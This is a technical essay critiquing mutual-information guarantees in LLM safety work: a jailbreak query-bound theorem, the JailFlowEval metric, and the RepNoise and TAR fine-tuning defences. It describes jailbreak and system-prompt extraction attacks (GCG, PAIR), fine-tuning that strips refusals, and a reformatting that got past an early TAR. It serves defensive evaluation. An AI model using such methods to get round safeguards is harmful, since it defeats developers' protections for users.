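Newer estimators need these checks too. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared simple nearest-neighbour methods, trained critics and diffusion models on data with known mutual information, and found "no universal winner". In one test, they paired photographs of the same class and summarised each photograph as 16 numbers. The true mutual information between the pairs ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was accurate to 0.01 nats. WKL, another nearest-neighbour method, had an error equal to the true value at every level, as it would if it always returned zero, which would make any defence look perfect. MINDE-J, a diffusion method, was off by about 4 nats when the true value was zero.

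Song and Ermon suggest three tests that don't require knowing the true value. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, processing a variable shouldn't raise it, and two independent copies of the data should give twice the estimate for one. On images, none of the estimators they examined passed all three. Methods that model the full distributions did badly when the information was low, as it would be under a successful defence, while critics did badly when it was high. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network to output the mutual information directly, passed the independence test approximately but failed the other two. The paper calls the reliability of estimators during optimisation an open challenge, which is a concern for any defence trained to lower an estimate.

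Developers can also plant a known amount of information. For example, they can insert one of 16 random code words into each prompt, arrange for the filter to pass it, and check that the estimate rises by about 4 bits. If it doesn't, the original estimate isn't evidence that the filter removes anything.

### A score that only looks like mutual information

Sometimes a paper uses the formula for mutual information on numbers that aren't probabilities of anything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *JailFlowEval* (a different team from IBProtector's), rewrote 2,827 harmful requests as routine steps in an office workflow, such as reviewing a draft, and tested ten models on them. Besides a harm score, they use a metric that they call mutual information. Each of the N prompts counts equally, and for prompt xᵢ and reply yⱼ they set

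p(yⱼ|xᵢ) = e^sᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ e^sᵢₖ

The paper then puts these values into the standard formula. This softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The paper doesn't define the scores sᵢⱼ, and the result isn't the probability that the model gives reply yⱼ to prompt xᵢ.

The scale of the scores can determine the metric's value. For example, with 100 prompts and 100 replies, and a score of 1 when the reply belongs to the prompt and 0 otherwise, the metric gives 0.014 bits. Multiplying every score by ten raises this to 6.57 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, even though no model's behaviour has changed.

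InfoNCE uses a similar softmax but averages over the pairs that actually occurred, which makes it a lower bound on mutual information. *JailFlowEval* weights every pair by the softmax itself, so its metric is not a bound. It interprets high values as a sign that successful harmful replies fit their tasks closely. That may be a reasonable use of a similarity score, but a harmless reply about bread can fit its prompt just as closely, so the metric gives no information about how likely a harmful reply is.

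### A minimum number of queries

*Bits Leaked per Query* goes further and uses a mutual information to derive a security limit. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an attempt to learn a target property T of the model. Every query returns an observable signal Z, such as the text of the reply, and I(Z;T) is the information that one query leaks. They claim that an attacker who wants an error probability of at most ε needs at least

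N = log₂(1/ε) ÷ I(Z;T)

queries. For adaptive attackers, who choose each query after seeing earlier replies, they use the largest leak that any single query allows. If the formula were right, a company could measure the leak and block users before they reach N queries. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, presents it as a way to balance rate limits against how much the model reveals.

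Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They compared four disclosure settings, in which the attacker sees:

- the reply
- the reply and the model's written reasoning
- the reply and the token probabilities
- all three

The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden system prompt or recover text it had been trained to forget. The adaptive attacks were versions of GCG and PAIR, and the non-adaptive one repeatedly paraphrased the request, up to a limit of 2,000 queries. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the reply, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

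The researchers then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. The formula predicts a slope of −1, so doubling the leak should halve the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97. For non-adaptive attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. The adaptive slopes also stayed near −1 when the researchers made the sampling less random, which lowered the estimated leak and raised the number of queries.

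### Testing the formula

The theorem is false, because it fails in a simple case that meets all its conditions. In this case, T is a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model reveals it whenever someone asks. One query leaks 1 bit, and the attacker then knows T for certain. But the formula gives a minimum of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 queries for an error of 1%, and 19.9 for an error of one in a million.

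The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which is correct. It limits how well anyone can guess a secret from a given amount of information. For a fair bit, an attacker with error probability ε must have learned at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability ε. If each query leaks at most I bits about T, the true minimum is

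N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) ÷ I

At ε = 0.01, h is 0.081, so this gives 0.92 queries for the model that reveals the bit, which agrees with the single query the attacker needs.

The error comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε). Substituting the larger quantity into Fano's inequality would give N · I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε). At ε = 0.01 the right-hand side is −5.6, so this bound is true but trivial. They instead write N · I ≥ log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

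The formula also fails when replies are noisy. In the next table, each reply shows the correct bit with the given probability, independently of the others, and the attacker takes a majority vote. The target error is 1%.

| Chance that a reply is correct | Leak per query, in bits | Minimum according to the formula | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 229 | 32 | about 135 |
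| 90% | 0.531 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.6 | 0.92 | 1 |

In every row, the attacker succeeds with fewer queries than the formula's supposed minimum. The first row matters most for setting a rate limit, because a service that allows 200 queries would look safe by the formula, but the attacker needs only about 135. The bound from Fano's inequality holds in every row, though in the first row it is well below the number of queries that a majority vote needs.

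Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that their minimum is tight, because an attacker who tests after every reply can match it. This argument uses a stated identity for a fair bit:

I(Z;T) = ½ [ D(p₁‖p₀) + D(p₀‖p₁) ]

where p₁ and p₀ are the distributions of the signal when T is 1 and 0. The identity can't hold, because I(Z;T) is at most 1 bit and the right-hand side has no upper limit. With replies that are correct 99% of the time, the left side is 0.92 bits and the right side 6.5. With replies that are always correct, the right side is infinite. Nor does the identity hold approximately for small leaks: at 60%, the two sides are 0.029 and 0.117 bits, a factor of four. The correct formula compares p₁ and p₀ with their average, not with each other. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the theorem, its proof and the identity in the version for the NeurIPS conference.

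### Large secrets and adaptive attackers

Fano's inequality is more useful when the secret is large, such as a hidden system prompt. For M equally likely secrets, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the standard form, here in bits:

error probability ≥ 1 − (information learned + 1) ÷ log₂ M

A system prompt of 100 random tokens holds 1,497 bits. If each query leaks 10 bits, an attacker who wants an error of at most 1% needs at least (0.99 × 1,497 − 1) ÷ 10, or about 148 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this bound, then simplify it to log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, which gives 0.66 queries here. The simplified bound is valid for a long secret but far too low to be useful, and it is too high for a one-bit secret.

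Even the version with 148 queries can fail when the attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Suppose a model holds a 10-bit password and a 1,000-bit secret. One query returns the password, and any query that contains the right password returns the secret. At the start, asking for the password leaks 10 bits, while guessing it leaks only about 1 bit on average, because a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of returning the secret. If we take 10 bits as the largest leak per query, Fano's inequality would give a minimum of about 100 queries to learn everything, but an adaptive attacker needs only two.

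The proof fails here because it assumes that no later query can leak more than the amount measured before the attack. To cover adaptive attackers, the bound must hold for anything they might already know, so it must be a maximum over distributions, like channel capacity, rather than the value for one distribution. Multi-turn jailbreaks work similarly when an early reply makes a later request more effective.

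### A jailbreak has no fixed secret

The theorem doesn't fit jailbreaks. It applies to a secret that stays the same throughout the attack and that the attacker has to guess. For jailbreaks, T is a success flag that a moderation classifier computes from the model's reply. Each reply has its own flag, and the attacker is trying to get a harmful reply, not to guess the flag.

If Z contains the whole reply that the classifier judged, then Z determines T, and I(Z;T) is simply the entropy of the flag. This has an absurd consequence:

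| Chance of a harmful reply per query | I(Z;T), in bits | Minimum according to the formula | Queries for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 582 | 4,603 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 | 582 | 1 |

A model that almost always refuses and one that almost always complies have the same leak and the same supposed minimum. As with the swapped replies in the toy model, mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome is harmful.

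Token probabilities and written reasoning also can't add information about a flag that the reply determines. If the estimate rises with more disclosure, the critic has become better at using the signal, the success rate has changed, or the signal didn't include the whole judged reply.

### Lower bounds in the wrong place

Even if the formula were correct, Kaneko and Baldwin's method of estimating the leak would weaken it. They calculate MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE and take the largest of the three, which they describe as conservative. Apart from the sampling problems above, the largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound. Because I(Z;T) is in the denominator, an estimate that is too low makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high. Suppose the true leak is 0.1 bits and the critic's estimate is only 0.02. The formula then gives 332 queries instead of 66, and a company that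 relies on it will set its rate limit too high.

Setting a safe limit requires an upper bound on the leak. A yes-or-no flag leaks at most 1 bit, but with that bound Fano's inequality gives a minimum of less than one query. A tighter bound would need a known signal distribution or a built-in limit, as with the encoder above.

### What the measurements still show

The measured query counts don't depend on the theorem. In these tests, adaptive attackers succeeded much sooner when they could see token probabilities or reasoning, which is a good reason to be careful about revealing either. Part of the reason they succeeded sooner is that GCG chooses its next suffix by comparing how likely the model is to accept or refuse. An attacker who can't see the token probabilities has to estimate them from sampled replies, and PAIR likewise gets less feedback for its next rewrite.

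The slopes are good evidence of a regular relationship between the estimated leak and the effort these particular attacks require. The text describes all the adaptive slopes as indistinguishable from −1 at the 5% level, but for DeepSeek-R1 the smallest p-value for a difference from −1 is 0.039. One p-value below 0.05 isn't surprising among so many tests.

A strong negative slope doesn't confirm the theorem, though. Suppose the leak consisted only of the flag's entropy, and only the success rate varied, from one in 1,000 to one in 30. The number of queries needed for a 99% chance of success would fall from 4,603 to 136 while the leak rose from 0.011 to 0.211 bits, giving a slope of about −1.2 even though there was no secret to discover. This can't fully explain the negative slope, because it would apply to the non-adaptive attacks as well, and their slopes were close to zero or positive. More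 likely, the estimated leak partly tracks how much useful feedback the attacker receives, and only attackers who use the feedback benefit from it.

Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than their formula allows. This shows only that GCG and PAIR didn't go below the formula's minimum on these models. A better attack could succeed with fewer queries at the same estimated leak. A company can therefore use the results to rank disclosure settings against known attacks, but not to decide how many queries are safe.

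## Checking a defence that removes harmful information from the weights

So far the attacker could change only the prompt. Someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it, and a short training run on harmful examples often undoes its refusals. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by removing the information that such retraining uses. Their method, RepNoise, comes with a theorem about mutual information, so a developer could easily present it as a guarantee.

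### What the attacker can do

The attacker downloads a chat model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on harmful questions with compliant answers. The defender can change the weights before release but has no control afterwards. The attack succeeds if the model's score on a harmfulness test exceeds a threshold φ the defender has chosen.

Rosati and colleagues want a defence to meet four conditions. The attacker should need as many training steps as possible. The model should stay as useful as before, and other people should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks. The defence should also work against harmful examples the defender never had.

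A guarantee for this situation covers training runs as well as prompts:

for every training run in a stated set S with at most T steps, harmfulness ≤ φ

The RepNoise theorem supplies no value for T. It only identifies the weights that should be hardest to retrain.

### The theorem

Rosati and colleagues start from a model by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, which treats training as a random path through the space of possible weights. Let θ₀ be the released weights, θ* the weights that do best on the harmful data, and L the loss on that data. In simplified form, the probability of getting from θ₀ to θ* is roughly

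e^(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)) × reachability

The reachability factor is supposed to shrink when the gradients along the path are large. According to the theorem, this probability is lowest for the released weights that minimise I(X;Z), where X is the harmful text and Z is its representation.

The proof relies on the initial loss on harmful text. Rosati and colleagues argue that a higher initial loss makes both factors smaller and is associated with a low I(Z;Y), where Y is the harmful text to be predicted. They also argue that minimising I(X;Z) minimises I(Z;Y).

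Raising L(θ₀) increases the first factor, which works against the defender. If L(θ*) is 1 nat and the defender raises L(θ₀) from 2 nats to 5, the factor grows from e¹ ≈ 2.7 to e⁴ ≈ 55. Under the formula, the transition therefore becomes more likely unless the reachability factor shrinks by a larger ratio.

The proof doesn't establish that it shrinks. One step is the claim that a higher loss means larger gradients, but the result cited for this relates the loss to mutual information and doesn't concern gradients. For a yes-or-no prediction that gives the right answer probability p, the loss is −ln p and its slope with respect to the network's output score has size 1 − p. Raising the loss tenfold, from 5 to 50 nats, therefore increases the size of the slope only from 0.993 to 1.000.

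A network with one weight shows that low mutual information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Let X be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the harmful target be X itself. The network computes Z = gX and predicts +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). If a defender sets g to 0, Z is zero for every input, so I(X;Z) is zero, the lowest possible value. The loss then has a slope of −½ in g. An attacker who takes one gradient step of size 10 raises g to 5, and the network then gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%. One step is enough because the input still contains the information, and the defender only stopped the network from passing it to Z.

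We also learn little about a real transformer from the theorem. By the injectivity result, I(X;Z) equals H(X) for almost every setting of the transformer's weights, so nearly every setting is a minimiser.

### The three-part loss

RepNoise trains the model to minimise

L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

L_stability is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and keeps the model useful. L_ascent is the prediction loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign in the formula, so training raises it, a method called gradient ascent. L_noise pushes the representations of harmful answers towards Gaussian noise. In practice, Rosati and colleagues take the logarithm of L_ascent, because it can otherwise grow until it dominates the other two terms.

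The defence applies the ascent and noise terms at every layer. For the ascent term, it feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's output layer and measures how well the output layer predicts the harmful answer.

Each harmful answer comes with a refusal to the same question. A mask exempts the tokens that the two texts share, which are mainly the question. This is sensible, because the model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it properly. But the method therefore deliberately leaves information about the harmful request in place and targets only information about the answer.

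### A high loss does not mean low information

Gradient ascent raises the loss of one particular decoder, the model's own output layer. Suppose Y is a fair binary label and the representation Z is a copy of Y. A decoder that always gives the wrong label a probability of 99% has a loss of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Yet Z still carries the full 1 bit of information about Y. An attacker who swaps the decoder's two outputs reduces the loss to 0.014 bits without changing Z.

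The reason is that the average loss has two parts:

loss = H(Y|Z) + average over z of D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) )

Here p(y|z) is the true distribution of the label given the representation, and q(y|z) is the decoder's prediction. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that no decoder can remove, and the divergence is the decoder's error. Gradient ascent can raise the divergence without limit while H(Y|Z) stays the same, so a high loss doesn't prove that the information is gone. A low loss does prove that information is present, since I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the loss.

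Rosati and colleagues saw this problem in practice when a defence with only the stability and ascent terms mostly changed the last layers, and the model quickly relearned harmful answers. They say this happened because I(X;Z) was still high, even though I(Z;Y) was low. A simpler explanation is that I(Z;Y) was never low and the ascent term had only damaged the decoder. Applying ascent at every layer damages the same decoder in more places.

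### What the noise term matches

The noise term is meant to close this gap. In the main text, it is the KL divergence between p(z|x), the distribution of representations for a given input, and a standard Gaussian. Averaged over inputs, it is an upper bound on I(X;Z), as in the variational bottleneck.

But in a deterministic network p(z|x) is a single point, and the KL divergence between a point and a Gaussian is infinite. Rosati and colleagues therefore use a different quantity in the code, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples of points:

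MMD² = average k(a,a′) + average k(n,n′) − 2 · average k(a,n)

The points a and a′ are activations from a batch of harmful texts, and n and n′ are random draws from the Gaussian. The kernel k is close to 1 for points near each other and close to 0 for distant ones. With enough data, MMD is near zero when the activations and the Gaussian draws have the same distribution.

The published algorithm pools the activations of the whole batch before comparing them with noise. It therefore matches the overall distribution p(z), not the distribution p(z|x) for each input, and this doesn't remove information. For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Z = Φ⁻¹(X), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Then X = 0.5 becomes Z = 0, and X = 0.975 becomes Z = 1.96. Z is exactly standard Gaussian, so its true MMD from Gaussian noise is zero, but applying Φ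 to Z recovers X exactly.

The same can happen with a harmful topic. Suppose half the harmful texts are about fraud and always get a positive Z, while the other half are about weapons and always get a negative Z. The distribution of Z over all the harmful texts can be exactly Gaussian even though the sign of Z reveals the topic.

The term can also be large when there is no information to remove. If a layer sent every harmful text to the same distant point, Z would carry no information about the text, but the MMD would be high. L_noise therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on I(X;Z). The estimate is also rough, because the batches contained only eight examples and the representations have thousands of dimensions.

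### The reported results

The method may still work for other reasons. Rosati and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat with BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm. The attacks trained the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. A classifier then scored the replies to held-out questions for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.05.

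| Defence | After the weakest listed attack | After the strongest listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More training on refusals | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Stability and ascent | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

This is a large difference, and ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o mini, also showed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, replies after the strongest attack were rated 4.27 without a defence and 1.81 with RepNoise. These are best-case figures, because the defender trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. When Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defence, such as crime or privacy, scores after attacks on those categories were still no higher than 0.14.

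The model also kept most of its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned harmless tasks as well as before. But it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 88%.

RepNoise had no clear effect on jailbreaks. GCG's success rate fell from 11% to 5% on 64 test cases (from about seven successes to three), which could easily be chance (p = 0.32). We therefore can't infer from a model's resistance to retraining that it also resists adversarial prompts.

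Rosati and colleagues also removed one term of the loss at a time. Without the noise term, the score after the strongest attack was 0.71, so the term contributes something. Without the ascent term, the score after the weakest attack was 0.77, compared with 0.47 for a model with no defence at all. The noise term, which is supposed to lower I(X;Z), therefore made relearning easier when used without ascent. They suggest that noising may have produced representations with less surplus information about the input, which are easier to learn from. That may be right, but the theorem predicts that such representations are harder to learn from.

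### Freezing layers

Rosati and colleagues believe that RepNoise works because it removes information at every depth of the network. To test this, they froze some of the 32 layers while training the defence, then attacked the model with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate.

| Layers frozen during the defence | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.55 |
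| 20 to 31 | 0.13 |
| The last layer only | 0.67 |
| (No defence at all) | 0.74 |

The defence clearly needs to change the early layers. This supports the claim about depth, but it doesn't show what the changes do. They could just as well make later training unstable, or move the harmful representations somewhere this attack doesn't reach.

Oddly, freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence, but freezing it together with the eleven layers before it did no damage. The most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between runs, in which case we can't learn much about depth from single runs.

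### Probes as evidence of removal

The most direct evidence for removal comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Rosati and colleagues collected the average activations of each layer on 15,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and trained a linear probe to identify the unsafe ones. The probe was significantly less accurate on a model defended with RepNoise than on the original, and attacking the defended model didn't restore its accuracy.

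But that model was an earlier version with β = 4. For the main version, with β = 0.001, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 below the original model's, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.065). If the probe was right 80% of the time on the original model, this drop would reduce the information it demonstrates from 0.278 to 0.272 bits.

The resistance results make this worse for the removal theory. In a comparison of settings, a model with β = 4 scored 0.65 after the strongest attack, while the main version scored 0.12. The setting that hid more from the probe was the one that failed, and the successful setting hid almost nothing. (The paper isn't consistent about what β does. Its main equation attaches β to ascent, and its algorithm attaches β to noise. The mismatch between hiding and resisting is the same either way.)

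A larger drop in the probe's accuracy wouldn't have shown that the defence removed the harmful information. A linear probe measures only what a linear decoder can use, while the attacker retrains the whole network. The probe also tests for the wrong information. It detects whether a text is harmful, which a model needs to know in order to refuse, but an attacker wants the knowledge that goes into a harmful answer. A model can lose the ability to recognise harmful text and still have that knowledge.

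Rosati and colleagues also plotted 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples along the two directions of greatest variance in the last layer. After RepNoise, the harmful points were much closer together. This is a change in geometry, like the clustering in the compression-phase experiments. A plot of two directions out of thousands also can't show that the others contain no harmful information.

### Failures in the original tests

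Rosati and colleagues report many of the defence's failures. The score rose to 0.74 with a higher learning rate than those in the main table, and also with 100 attack questions from HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the HEx-PHI score to 0.01. The defence therefore seems to depend on including similar data, because changing the source of the questions shouldn't matter so much if the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

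The result was similar for toxic text. After a weak attack that gave the models toxic sentences to continue, a model defended on BeaverTails scored 0.63 for toxicity, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model.

The defence is also fragile in ways that don't fit with removing information. The strongest attack succeeded with two of the three random seeds in one table, with scores of 0.75 and 0.77. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised the score from 0.12 to 0.74. A second pass over the defence data raised it to 0.78, although more training should remove more information if the defence works by removing it.

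### Independent re-tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the main attacks on the released RepNoise model with the original code. Their only change was to shuffle the attack data, which the original code always used in the same order, giving the same result every time. The published scores were within the range of their five runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five attacked models was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

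They then ran the attacks with a standard training library instead of the custom code. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model was about as vulnerable as the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, although the 2024 paper describes its test samples as unseen. When they used separate data for each purpose, they found no significant difference between the model with RepNoise and the model without it.

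In their most informative test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. Training on unrelated data can't restore information a model has lost, and the examples contained no harmful answers, so the ability must still have been in the weights. This is much stronger evidence than a probe would give, because the test uses the whole network as the decoder.

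The original paper contains a hint of the same problem. After fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset, the undefended model rose from 1.02 to 1.68 on the 5-point harm scale, and a model defended with RepNoise rose from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because 2.13 is still low, but the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues ran similar tests on Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) and found the same problem as with RepNoise. This defence first pushes harmful representations towards random vectors and then trains against simulated attacks. Its developers had reported that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps. The defended model answered about 25% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology correctly, as expected from guessing. For each of three published attacks, the best of five runs raised accuracy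 above 60%, close to the original model's 71%. Training only on the data that TAR was meant to preserve also recovered much of the accuracy.

The testers got past an early version of TAR without retraining the model. When they put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose above 45%. A later version fixed this, but it often replied to harmless biology questions with gibberish, and its score on school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%.

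*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), compared defences under the same conditions. It found that defences designed for one phase, such as before or after fine-tuning, rarely work against attacks from another. It also found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

### Added cost to the attacker

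Rosati and colleagues didn't claim that RepNoise stops every attack. They wrote in a footnote to the 2024 paper that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence", and they count it as successful if an attack needs more training than the attacker has the resources for. Qi and colleagues agree that such methods may make an attack harder in some cases.

The added cost seems small, though. Rosati and colleagues estimate that one run of their main attack takes 26 minutes and costs at most 1.40 Canadian dollars in rented hardware. An attacker who needs five attempts to get a lucky run would pay about 7 dollars.

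Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), including several members of the RepNoise team, later measured how many training steps it takes to undo a range of defences. They applied the defences to Llama-3.1-8B and retrained the models on dangerous biology. With RepNoise, accuracy rose from 0.325 to between 0.62 and 0.65 within about 40 steps at every learning rate except the lowest, where it was still 0.47 after 510 steps. At the other learning rates, TAR lasted two to three times as long as RepNoise, but that was still only 66 to 126 steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* states that "no existing training resistance methods provide theoretical guarantees", which covers RepNoise, including its theorem.

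The same paper also describes SpecDef, a different way to slow the attacker that doesn't use mutual information. SpecDef scales up some of the largest singular values of a weight matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs) and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss curves much more sharply in some directions. Training has to take small steps to stay stable in those directions, so progress in all the others becomes slow.

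For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If one direction has a curvature of 10,000 instead, the step size has to be around 1/10,000, and reducing the error in the other directions to 1% of its starting value takes about 46,000 steps.

SpecDef shows again that the speed of relearning and the amount of information are separate quantities. The following layer can undo its changes exactly, so the network loses no information, yet training slows down. By contrast, the representation in the one-weight network above had no information, yet relearning took one step.

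This approach comes with a proof that standard training methods need more steps as the curvature increases. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that, for their method and a broad class of similar ones, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training. The only drawback for the attacker is that the model grows in proportion to the number of layers treated. The researchers therefore offer SpecDef as protection against accidental misuse, and conclude that stopping a determined attacker will need methods that don't work by slowing down training.

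## Asking whether little information means few harmful outputs

Suppose a mutual information passes the earlier checks: it is finite, it depends on the weights, and the developers know its exact value. We can still infer very little about harmful replies from a low value, because mutual information measures how much the replies vary with the prompt, regardless of what they contain.

### Harm without information, and information without harm

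A model that ignores its prompt and always prints the same phishing email has I(X;R) = 0, the lowest possible value, yet every reply is harmful. A model that prints the email 30% of the time, whatever the prompt, and refuses otherwise also has zero mutual information, and its harm rate is 30%.

A model could refuse each of 1,000 equally likely requests but name the request in its refusal ("I can't help with picking locks"). Every reply then identifies the prompt, so I(X;R) is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, yet none of the replies is harmful.

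Removing information can even increase harm, because a model needs information about the prompt to refuse the right requests. Half of the prompts in the four-prompt toy model are phishing requests, and the model helps with those a quarter of the time, so it helps with phishing in 12.5% of all conversations. Suppose a biased coin chose each reply instead, with the same overall mix of 5/8 help and 3/8 refusal. The mutual information would fall from 0.704 bits to zero, and the share of conversations in which the model helps with phishing would rise to ½ × 5/8 = 31.25%.

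### Rare triggers

A developer might respond by tracking only whether the reply is harmful. Let F be 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. I(X;F) then ignores the wording of refusals, but it is still an average over prompts.

Suppose one prompt always produces a harmful reply and no other prompt ever does. The prompt determines the flag, so I(X;F) equals the flag's entropy, which depends only on how often the trigger occurs in the traffic:

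| How often the trigger occurs | I(X;F), in bits | Success rate of an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 | 100% |

For the one-in-a-million trigger prompt, the KL divergence between the flag's distribution and its distribution across all prompts is 19.9 bits. Mutual information averages over prompts, so this value gets a weight of one in a million.

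Real adversarial suffixes are much rarer than one in a million in ordinary traffic. If prompts were random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and exactly one of them worked as a trigger, I(X;F) would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ bits, which no estimator could distinguish from zero. Even a hundred one-in-a-million triggers would together give only 0.0015 bits, far below the 0.12-bit uncertainty of Abdelaleem and colleagues' procedure on a test that suited it.

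### The limit that does follow

A low mutual information does limit one thing: how much more often an event happens than it would if replies had nothing to do with prompts. Let E be a set of prompt–reply pairs, for example those in which the reply carries out a harmful request made in the prompt. We need two probabilities:

- p is the probability of E in real use.
- q is the probability of E if we shuffle the replies, so that each prompt gets a reply written for a randomly chosen prompt.

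The derivation takes three steps. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the real pairs and the shuffled pairs. If we replace every pair with a yes or no, depending on whether it belongs to E, the divergence can't grow, because processing never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. What remains is the divergence between a coin with probability p and a coin with probability q, so

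p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ I(X;R)

with I in nats. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, turn this into a limit on p. Once p is above q, the left side rises with p, so there is a largest p that satisfies the inequality. If I is ln(1/q) or more, p can be as high as 1.

There are also two simpler formulas. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), for instance, derives the first from the inequality above: p ≤ (I + ln 2) ÷ ln(1/q). The second is p ≤ q + √(I/2). For q = 0.1%, the three limits are:

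| I(X;R), in nats | Exact limit on p | First simple formula | Second simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.75% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% | no limit |

An assessor who finds one of the simple formulas in a paper should therefore solve the exact inequality instead, which takes a few lines of code. Issa and colleagues show that this inequality gives the best possible limit if we know only q and the KL divergence.

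At 0.1 nats, the event can happen up to 37 times as often as it would by chance, and even this limit is less useful for a defence than it looks.

The limit is informative only for events that depend on how prompt and reply match. Whether a reply is a phishing email, for example, depends only on the reply. Shuffling doesn't change how many phishing emails the model writes, so q equals p and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ I, which is always true.

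Using mutual information this way also requires knowing q. A developer can estimate q by shuffling the replies and asking a judge to label the new pairs, but could instead ask the same judge to label the real pairs and estimate p directly. Mutual information is therefore useful here only when q is known in advance.

Finally, p is a share of all traffic, so if 1% of prompts are harmful requests, the model could comply with every one of them and p would be 1%, well below 3.75%.

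### When the attacker chooses the prompts

Both p and I depend on the distribution of prompts, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from the developers' distribution. Even if at most 3.75% of outputs on ordinary traffic are harmful, a group of prompts that makes up less than 3.75% of that traffic could produce harmful outputs every time, and an attacker needs to find only one such prompt.

The inequality still holds under the attacker's distribution, but it no longer limits harmful replies. An attacker who sends only the trigger always sends the same prompt, so the mutual information between prompt and reply is zero. Shuffling identical prompts changes nothing, so p and q are both 1. The inequality then implies only that harmful replies are no more common than they would be by chance.

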